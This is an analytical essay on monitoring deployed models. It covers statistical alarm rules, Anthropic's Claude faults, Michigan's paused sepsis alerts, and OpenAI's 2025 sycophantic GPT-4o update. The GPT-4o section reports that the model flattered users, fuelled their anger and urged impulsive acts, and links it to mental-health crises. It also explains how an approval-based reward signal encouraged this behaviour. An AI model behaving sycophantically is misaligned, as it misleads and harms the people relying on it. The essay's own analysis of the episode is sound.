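In a worked example in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5. The process shifts by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The next five readings are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43, none of which would be alarming alone. The running total rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and then 5.91, which exceeds *h* and raises the alarm on the fifth reading after the shift.

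A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table shows the average number of readings before an alarm, with *k* at 0.5. Most of the row for a threshold of 5 comes from the same chapter, and the figure for the smallest shift comes from the statistical software maker JMP. The other rows use the same method.

| Threshold | No change (false alarm) | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of ½ | Shift of ¼ |
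|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 27 | 74 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 38 | 139 |
| 6 | about 1,300 | 12.4 | 51 | about 250 |

With one reading a day, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 reduces false alarms from one every five and a half months to one every fifteen months. It also delays detection of a large shift by two more days, which most organisations would gladly accept, and of the smallest shift by 65 more days. A team can tune the rule to small shifts by lowering *k*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best value as half the size of the shift, so the team has to guess how bad a fault will be before it happens.

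Suppose Anthropic had run 1,000 test items a day on its live Sonnet 4 servers. With an 80% pass rate, chance alone would give the daily score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a fall of 0.64 points would be a shift of half a standard deviation. With a threshold of 5, the alarm would have come after 38 days on average, around 12 September, if the fault had stayed at 0.8%. That is later than the actual fix. With 4,000 items a day, the shift would have been a full standard deviation, and the alarm would have come in about ten days, in the middle of August. Both schedules use about 40,000 items, so testing more each day gathers the same amount of evidence sooner. During the worst hour of 31 August, a single run of 1,000 items would have been enough.

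Using fixed test items also rules out changes in what users ask for, the kind of outside shift that troubled hospitals during the Covid pandemic.

### Faults that come and go

Intermittent faults weaken the evidence because healthy readings dilute the bad ones. If a fault worsens every other reading by one standard deviation, the average shift is only half a standard deviation, and the delay in the table grows from about 10 readings to nearly 40. The running total tends to fall between the bad readings.

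The same effect occurs when a fault affects only some servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way for outsiders to detect changes to a model, by requesting a single token and recording the probabilities the model assigned. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. Their method detects any change, good or bad. But one request an hour would have reached a server affected by Anthropic's routing fault only about once every five days, so even a very sensitive check would mostly have tested healthy servers.

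The remedy is to test groups of servers separately instead of averaging their results. If each test item has a 20% chance of failing on a working server, two in a row will fail only 4% of the time. Assuming that every misrouted request fails, two short requests to the million-token servers would therefore have been enough to meet the 5% test, instead of 48,000. The difficulty is knowing which servers to test, since a team that checked 100 groups of healthy servers this way would get about four false alarms.

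Anthropic said users' reports of specific changes helped it isolate the faults. Sticky routing concentrated the bad answers on particular people, who could see a decline that was nearly invisible in the average. Someone who gets ten bad answers in a row has good evidence that something is wrong with their service, even when the overall pass rate has fallen by less than a percentage point.

### A deliberate trade-off in 2026

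The second episode involved three changes to Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The models had not changed, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

One of the changes was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks, and on 4 March 2026 Anthropic made medium the default. A message in the program explained why, and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

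Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic kept the new default but tried to make the setting easier to notice by adding startup notices and a selector, and by bringing back a keyword that requested more reasoning. Most users stayed on medium, perhaps because they were content with it. But many people never change a default, and some may not have known that the setting explained their bad results.

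Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, publicly defended the change. He said that users had complained that Claude consumed too many tokens, and that Anthropic had announced the change in the changelog and inside the program. These are fair points, and choosing a default is a matter of judgement, unlike fixing a bug. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Pro plan users of Claude's desktop program or Cowork, a related product, could not change the default.

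Anthropic now calls lowering the default effort "the wrong tradeoff" and says it reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days. According to the changelog, however, it restored high effort that day only for Team and Enterprise customers and people using an API key or a cloud platform. Its release notes for 20 to 24 April list the return to high effort for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, about seven weeks after Anthropic lowered the default.

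### A bug and a prompt

The other two changes did harm that Anthropic had not expected. On 26 March the company tried to make sessions that had been idle for more than an hour cheaper and faster to resume, by deleting the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program deleted old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also made them reach their usage limits sooner.

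The bug lasted 15 days. The change that caused it had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Once engineers started looking, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

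On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately removed the instruction, four days after adding it. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,200 items in each of two separate samples, or about 700 items run on both versions if 10% of results change. A moderately sized test set could therefore detect the drop if it covered the right tasks.

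### Criticism of Anthropic's silence

Some of the public evidence against Claude was weak. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reported that the first score came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. If each task were a simple pass or fail with an 80% chance of passing, a six-task score and a thirty-task score would typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone. A company that sees many claims like this has a reason to discount later ones.

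More substantial evidence came on 2 April, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had begun editing code before it had read enough of it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Cherny replied that she had misread some of the data, because Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from users, a change that did not reduce the reasoning itself. He may well have been right about that, but he also pointed to the lower effort setting as a likely cause of what users were seeing, and the caching bug was deleting Claude's reasoning when she published. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* later judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched the three causes.

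Many users thought Anthropic had treated them as the problem. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of them accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting" anyone who raised concerns. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but called the month-long wait "crummy".

Others suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, but it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. In late March it had tightened usage limits at peak hours for that reason. Individual subscribers on fixed monthly plans waited longest for high effort to return, while customers who pay by usage were among the first to get it back. That order fits a shortage of computing power but doesn't prove one. If there was a shortage, restoring high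 effort would have been harder for Anthropic than it acknowledges in its postmortem.

A company can warn its users long before it is ready to disable anything. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, argued in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that developers need to hear that a company is investigating a problem even before it knows the cause. On 9 September, five days after fixing the routing fault, Anthropic published the fault's dates in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. An earlier warning might have caused needless worry if the complaints had proved unfounded, but it would have let users check their work more carefully or switch to another model while Claude stayed online.

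### Not knowing and not acting

For most of August 2025, Anthropic could not tell that Sonnet 4 had a fault. The fault affected only 0.8% of requests, so the evidence was faint, and the symptoms of the other faults soon made it harder to interpret. Anthropic was partly responsible because it had not tested its live servers, but that was a mistake in preparation. There is no sign that anyone recognised the fault in those weeks and decided to leave it.

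The six days from 29 August to 4 September are harder to excuse. The fault was now large enough to detect with a small test, and Anthropic knew that complaints had risen. It seems to have missed the connection between the complaints and its recent changes rather than refused to act. But it could have undone those changes instead of waiting to learn which was responsible, much as it later rolled back Sonnet 4 on suspicion. Undoing the server change of 29 August would presumably have returned the routing fault to its earlier level.

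The caching bug and the prompt change in 2026 were also mostly failures to recognise the fault. An early rollback to the version of Claude Code from before 26 March, based on complaints alone, would have removed the caching bug at once, but it would also have removed two weeks of other repairs, including security fixes.

The effort setting was different because Anthropic knew what it had changed and when, and knew that the change made Claude slightly less intelligent. It heard the complaints soon afterwards and could have reversed the change by setting a new default. Nearly all of the 34 days, and of the seven weeks for individual subscribers, passed because Anthropic was unwilling to act on users' reports. It had an honest reason, since other users had complained about slowness and cost. Better statistics would not have shortened the delay much. At most, they would have shown more precisely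 how much intelligence the company was trading for speed.

Anthropic's remedies mainly address its failures to know that something was wrong. In 2026 it promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every change to the standing instructions on each model, and to release risky changes gradually after a trial period. Gradual release should help a lot, because it lets the company compare users who have a change with users who don't. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain its product decisions. It did not say how many complaints would make it reverse a change before it had found the cause. A CUSUM on user reports could trigger such a reversal with a known rate of false alarms. A false alarm about the effort setting would have meant longer waits for some users and a larger computing bill for Anthropic.

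## Hospital sepsis alerts during COVID-19 and shifts that may reverse

Anthropic could fix most of Claude's faults by reversing its own changes, but hospitals had no software change to reverse in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 changed who their patients were. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a model that warned staff about sepsis began sending so many alerts that the hospital turned them off in April, within four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital acted on little evidence. Nobody knew whether the change in patients would last, and every way of dealing with it was likely to leave some patients worse off.

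### What an alert asks of staff

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that makes organs fail. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

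Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, built the Epic Sepsis Model to read each patient's electronic record every 20 minutes and produce a score from 0 to 100. The score is meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's operations committee chose to send an alert at scores of 6 or above, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. With a threshold that low, most alerts will be false even if the scores are accurate.

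An alert prompts a nurse or doctor to stop and examine a patient, and leaves any treatment to them. Epic's *Diagnosing Pediatric Sepsis Within Two Minutes* (2020) describes how this worked in a separate scheme for children at Michigan. A nurse was notified by phone, was supposed to screen the child for sepsis immediately, and called in the rest of the care team if necessary. The team could then order blood tests or start antibiotics and fluids.

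The model was weak even before the pandemic. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, tested it with colleagues on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. It raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight people to find one case. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

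### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how sepsis alerts changed when COVID-19 arrived. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The researchers aligned each hospital's records by the week of its first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

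| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of this rise came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, not from the model. The patients who stayed away were healthier than those who remained. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14% without changing the number of alerts. Their absence does not explain the 410 extra alerts a day, which came from sicker patients, a model that COVID-19 had made less reliable, or both.

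Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct. In the first wave, more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 went to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients who were in danger. Even those alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had built their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

### A decision based on nurses' reports

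Michigan's nurses were the first to report that alerts had risen to a level that "felt untenable", Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. His committee then decided to turn the alerts off.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but the wards were now filling with people whose fever was caused by a virus. Singh co-wrote the letter, so this is partly the committee's own account.

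The letter calls the alerts "spurious", which goes further than the evidence. Four months later Singh was also an author of the 24-hospital study, which did not test the alerts' accuracy and said that the share of patients with alerts could have risen because patients were sicker. If nurses had more alerts than they could answer, the committee had a reason to act whether the alerts were true or false. Michigan's committee made its decision without waiting to learn the cause of the alerts, whereas Knight's engineers kept SMARS connected while they looked for the cause of its orders.

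Michigan also acted quickly. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of alerts barely rose until the second week after the first case and jumped in the third. If Michigan followed the same course, the committee acted within a week or two of the jump. Unlike many organisations, Michigan gave its nurses somewhere to report the trouble and had a committee with the authority to stop the alerts. It was also Epic's customer, so turning off the alerts presumably lost it no business.

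### What patients lose under each choice

The committee could have paused the alerts, raised the threshold, retrained the model or waited. The best choice depended on how long the shift would last, which nobody knew in April 2020.

When a hospital pauses a sepsis model, staff miss some cases that the model would have caught. Singh's earlier test gives a rough idea of how many. Out of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 who did not get antibiotics in time. At Michigan's usual volume, that comes to about 14 patients a month. The pause probably delayed treatment for fewer patients than that, since an alert doesn't guarantee faster treatment and the hospital had fewer patients than usual.

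Kamran and colleagues give a stronger reason to think that the loss was small. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, using only the scores from before staff had ordered any test or treatment for sepsis. A patient with sepsis had a 47% chance of scoring higher than one without, slightly worse than a coin toss. Of the patients the model flagged at that stage, 5% had sepsis, about the same proportion as among all patients. Most of the model's apparent accuracy had come from data showing that doctors were already treating the patient. Random alerts would still reach a few overlooked patients, which is why the count was 183 rather than zero.

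Other hospitals might have lost more by pausing their alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death in emergency departments with alerts. Other changes may explain part of that difference, because hospitals that install alerts often improve their sepsis care in other ways too. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, a trial of Epic's alerts went well enough to end early, and the hospital turned them on for all emergency patients. Epic's director of nursing, who had an interest in the result, gave this account in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* and credited MetroHealth's teamwork as well as the software.

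Raising the alert threshold instead of pausing the model would have kept some of the benefit. The 24 hospitals would have had to suppress 30% of alerts to get from 1,363 a day back to 953. If the model ranked patients no better than chance, this would have lost 30% of the cases it caught, whereas a pause loses all of them. With a better model, most of the suppressed alerts would have been false. A higher threshold is also as easy to reverse as a pause. But it would not have restored the earlier relationship between fever and sepsis, and the committee would have had to keep adjusting it as alerts went on rising. Finlayson and colleagues don't say whether the committee considered it.

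Retraining was hardly possible. Epic had fixed the original model's weights using data from three other health organisations, and hospitals could not tune it to their own patients until the second version came out in 2022. Michigan also saw only about 140 sepsis cases in an average month, too few to train a model well on a new disease. And a model fitted to wards full of COVID-19 patients could have become inaccurate again as soon as elective surgery resumed.

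Retraining makes more sense when a shift is permanent. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model developed on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it used to. A shift like that will not reverse, so waiting for it to pass does not help. For sudden events such as a new disease, Finlayson and colleagues recommend either temporary deactivation or retraining, depending on the cause.

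Waiting would have been best if the surge had lasted only a few days, but it took up nurses' attention. The 410 extra alerts a day averaged only about 17 for each of the 24 hospitals, but the larger hospitals generally saw a rise while the smaller ones varied, and staff were already stretched. Overloaded nurses may also start to ignore alerts, including the true ones. If everyone ignores the model, patients are no better protected than if it were off, and some staff may still believe it is protecting them.

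The pause looks reasonable for a model this weak. It also seems to have been only partial. Kamran and colleagues had scores for patients up to December 2020, so the model apparently kept scoring patients without alerting staff. When staff see a warning, they act to prevent the outcome it predicts, so a correct warning can look like a false one afterwards, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Silent scores avoid this problem and can show when a model is fit to use again.

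### Failures that produce no complaints

People report excess alerts because they are annoying, but they may not notice when a model sends too few. One model that sent too few was Conversation Connect, which the University of Pennsylvania's health system used to estimate the chance that a cancer outpatient would die within 180 days. From January 2019 it prompted doctors to consider discussing end-of-life wishes with patients whose risk was 10% or more.

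*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 appointments. The model missed 41.0% of high-risk cases before the pandemic and 57.5% from June to December 2020. The death rate was similar in both periods, but the share of appointments the model rated high-risk fell from 34.7% to 28.2%.

The cause was a change in how patients used the clinic. Video and telephone appointments rose from almost none to 26.4% of the total, and the share of appointments with no recent blood tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The model gave patients without tests an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with tests. Some patients without tests were presumably healthier, but others had probably stayed at home.

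A "routine tech checkup" revealed the decline, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Parikh and colleagues posted their results on 1 March 2022, fourteen months after their study period ended and about two years after the pandemic began. The health system may have known about the decline before then. Parikh told KFF Health News that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation a patient needed, and that some of those conversations might have spared people unnecessary chemotherapy.

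Disabling this model would have made things worse, because it still flagged more than two-fifths of the high-risk cases and doctors would have had no prompts without it. The journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), found no marked fall in the model's overall ability to tell high-risk patients from others. Lowering the 10% threshold would therefore probably have restored many of the missing prompts. The study was published while the model was still in use. It urged care in retraining models on pandemic data.

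The US Veterans Health Administration had a similar experience with a score that estimates which of its five million primary-care patients will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* that the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between 2016 and 2021, which meant 18,288 more false positives. Almost all of the change came with the pandemic.

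Kolla and colleagues' figures suggest something milder than a failing model. The score always flags the top 10% of patients. Over those years the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died fell by about a fifth, and so did the number whom the score correctly flagged. It found 48% of these veterans at both the start and the end. It correctly flagged fewer because there were fewer to find, and that could reverse when people returned to hospitals. Kolla and colleagues warn against "premature decommissioning", and their results are a good argument for finding out why a performance figure has fallen before retiring a model because of it.

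### Monitoring and retirement since 2025

Most American hospitals now say they check their models. ASTP, the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records systems in 2024. Among those hospitals, 82% evaluated accuracy and 79% did some monitoring after a model went live, as Healthcare Dive reported. Fewer evaluated or monitored all or most of their models.

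*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, gives a much gloomier account, in which hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they use and monitoring seldom gets funding. Both can be true, because a hospital that monitors one model out of twenty counts towards the 79%. Money is part of the difficulty, since a team at Stanford needed 115 hours of work, spread over eight to ten months, to audit two models. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, told a panel that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinics.

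The hospital decides whether to use a model and is responsible for switching it off, even if the vendor supplies updates. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that health systems using AI have a duty to be able to disable alerts rapidly. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework published in August 2026, proposes that every model have a named clinical owner and an oversight body. The two would agree before launch on what should trigger a review, such as more false positives or missed cases.

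In practice, three-quarters of the hospitals that ASTP surveyed said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four or more. Committees and department heads were the most common. Several reviewers may catch more faults, but a body that is accountable for evaluating a model may not have the authority to stop it, and a nurse with a complaint may not know which body does.

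There seems to be no reliable count of how often hospitals switch models off. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence about how hospitals govern models in routine use. The history of Epic's sepsis model suggests that organisations are slow to retire them. Several outside studies had found the original version inaccurate, and Epic released a replacement in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. It found the new version more accurate at all four health systems tested, though the new version still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following twelve hours.

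Michigan, one of the four systems, had turned the original model's alerts back on at some point after the 2020 pause and kept them on until it switched to the new version in late 2024. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently and compare them, but all four systems had come to depend on the alerts for patient care.

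## GPT-4o and the conflict between usage figures and staff misgivings

Michigan's committee turned off its sepsis alerts largely because nurses said the number of alerts felt untenable. OpenAI had a similar warning in April 2025, when some of its expert testers thought that a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, "felt" slightly off. But a trial had shown that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. Within four days, the company began undoing the release. Retiring GPT-4o altogether took much longer, partly because many people had become attached to it.

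The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that please users even when those answers are inaccurate or bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal,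 which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the decision from inside the company, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then compared these in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. Results from OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions had generally been good too, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed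 such a test in 2022.

The last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before the release but had not measured it.

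| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and complaints begin at once |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and, late that night, changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | The full rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours |

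The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing it was a quick way to reduce the flattery while engineers carried out the rollback gradually to keep the service stable. OpenAI acted much faster than Anthropic did with Claude's faults, and this fault was much easier to see. When someone mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential, and anyone could repeat the test.

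### Why the figure won

OpenAI says it had to choose between positive results and its testers' "subjective flags", and that it launched the model because trial users had liked it. The company now describes this as the wrong decision.

OpenAI's release rules favoured usage figures over staff misgivings. A failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but those evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had no comparable rule for blocking a model with an unhealthy personality. The testers could voice misgivings but had no recognised authority to stop the release.

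Managers could also see from a usage figure what they would give up by holding HH back, whereas "slightly off" gave them no idea how much damage it might do. Fear of blame favoured a launch too, since managers could point to good figures to defend a bad release, but nobody could prove that a release held back on a colleague's feeling would have gone wrong. By then OpenAI, which needed the business to grow, had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success.

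Yet the trial gave almost no information about the testers' worry. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked whether users approved of it. Both a flattering model and a helpful one are likely to pass that check. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, that testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, and that 90% of both kinds do well with trial users. An objection from the testers raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. A good trial result leaves it at 25%, because faulty and sound updates are equally likely to produce one.

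An A/B test also measures averages, while the worst harm from a chatbot may fall on very few people. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update doubled that share, a trial would need about 26,000 users on each version to detect the change, by the same standard as for Claude's routing fault. Someone would also have had to check conversations for signs of distress, which OpenAI was not yet doing in April 2025.

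### The case for trusting the figure

In the example above, three out of four of the testers' objections are false alarms. The real proportion is unknown, but it could be high, because a few specialists are not typical of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week, and tone is partly a matter of taste. If a company held back every update that somebody disliked, its users would miss many improvements. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so it had little history for judging how reliable its testers' feelings were.

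These are reasons not to decide on a release because of a misgiving alone, but the misgiving could still have justified a delay. A false alarm before a release wastes only the time it takes to check. OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy and could have held HH back until one was ready. If there is a 25% chance of a fault, a delay is worthwhile if a faulty release would do more than four times as much harm as the delay.

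Once a model is out, the same usage figure makes it harder to withdraw. The gain that justified the launch becomes part of the company's results, so a withdrawal shows up almost at once as a loss. The company has no such figure for the harm it avoids. A high rate of users coming back also means that more people are building habits around the model. None of this protected HH, which had been out for only a few days and which OpenAI's most vocal users hated. It seems to have mattered more for the versions before and after HH.

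### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version of GPT-4o from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for another 100 days.

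The rollback removed the worst version but not the fault, and going back one more version might not have removed it either. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about GPT-4o. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked staff to look into it. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it was a reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit.

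Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. His conversations about suicide began before HH came out, so they count against the versions that OpenAI kept or returned to.

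### New release rules and the lawsuits

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would block a launch on testers' judgement if necessary, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

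The promises address the mistake made in April, since staff misgivings can now count without figures to support them. It is less clear how strong those misgivings must be, or who decides when testers' concerns conflict with the figures. The promises also concern launches, and set no level of harm at which OpenAI would withdraw a model already in use.

The pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

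The lawsuits have added more allegations than evidence about the April decision. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases that blame ChatGPT for mental health problems and suicides to be coordinated. Eight US states filed their own suits in October. The states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If internal documents come out in court, they may show whether anyone at OpenAI saw sycophancy that way. The families were still pursuing their claims in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. For now the best sources on the release of HH are OpenAI's own account and what its employees told reporters.

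### A removal that lasted days

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) explains that one aim was to spare users a confusing menu of models. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), and about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

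Altman gave way the next day and said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users had announced they were cancelling their subscriptions, and others complained that the change had broken their working routines.

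*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other practical purposes, with some overlap. One person wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who had used the model as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden loss a huge blow. The posts illustrate the attachment, but they can't be used to estimate how common it was because they came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English about a cause they cared about.

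OpenAI retreated only for paying users. They could choose GPT-4o, which had been the default for hundreds of millions of people, while free users stayed on GPT-5. In September OpenAI also began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. Together these steps partly restricted GPT-4o, protecting most users from its faults while leaving it available for work. But the people who paid to keep it probably included many of those most attached to it, and some of them had kept it for the emotional conversations, so the switching became another grievance.

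### Retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models offered more warmth and better help with creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, gives another reason: officials said in internal meetings that OpenAI had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

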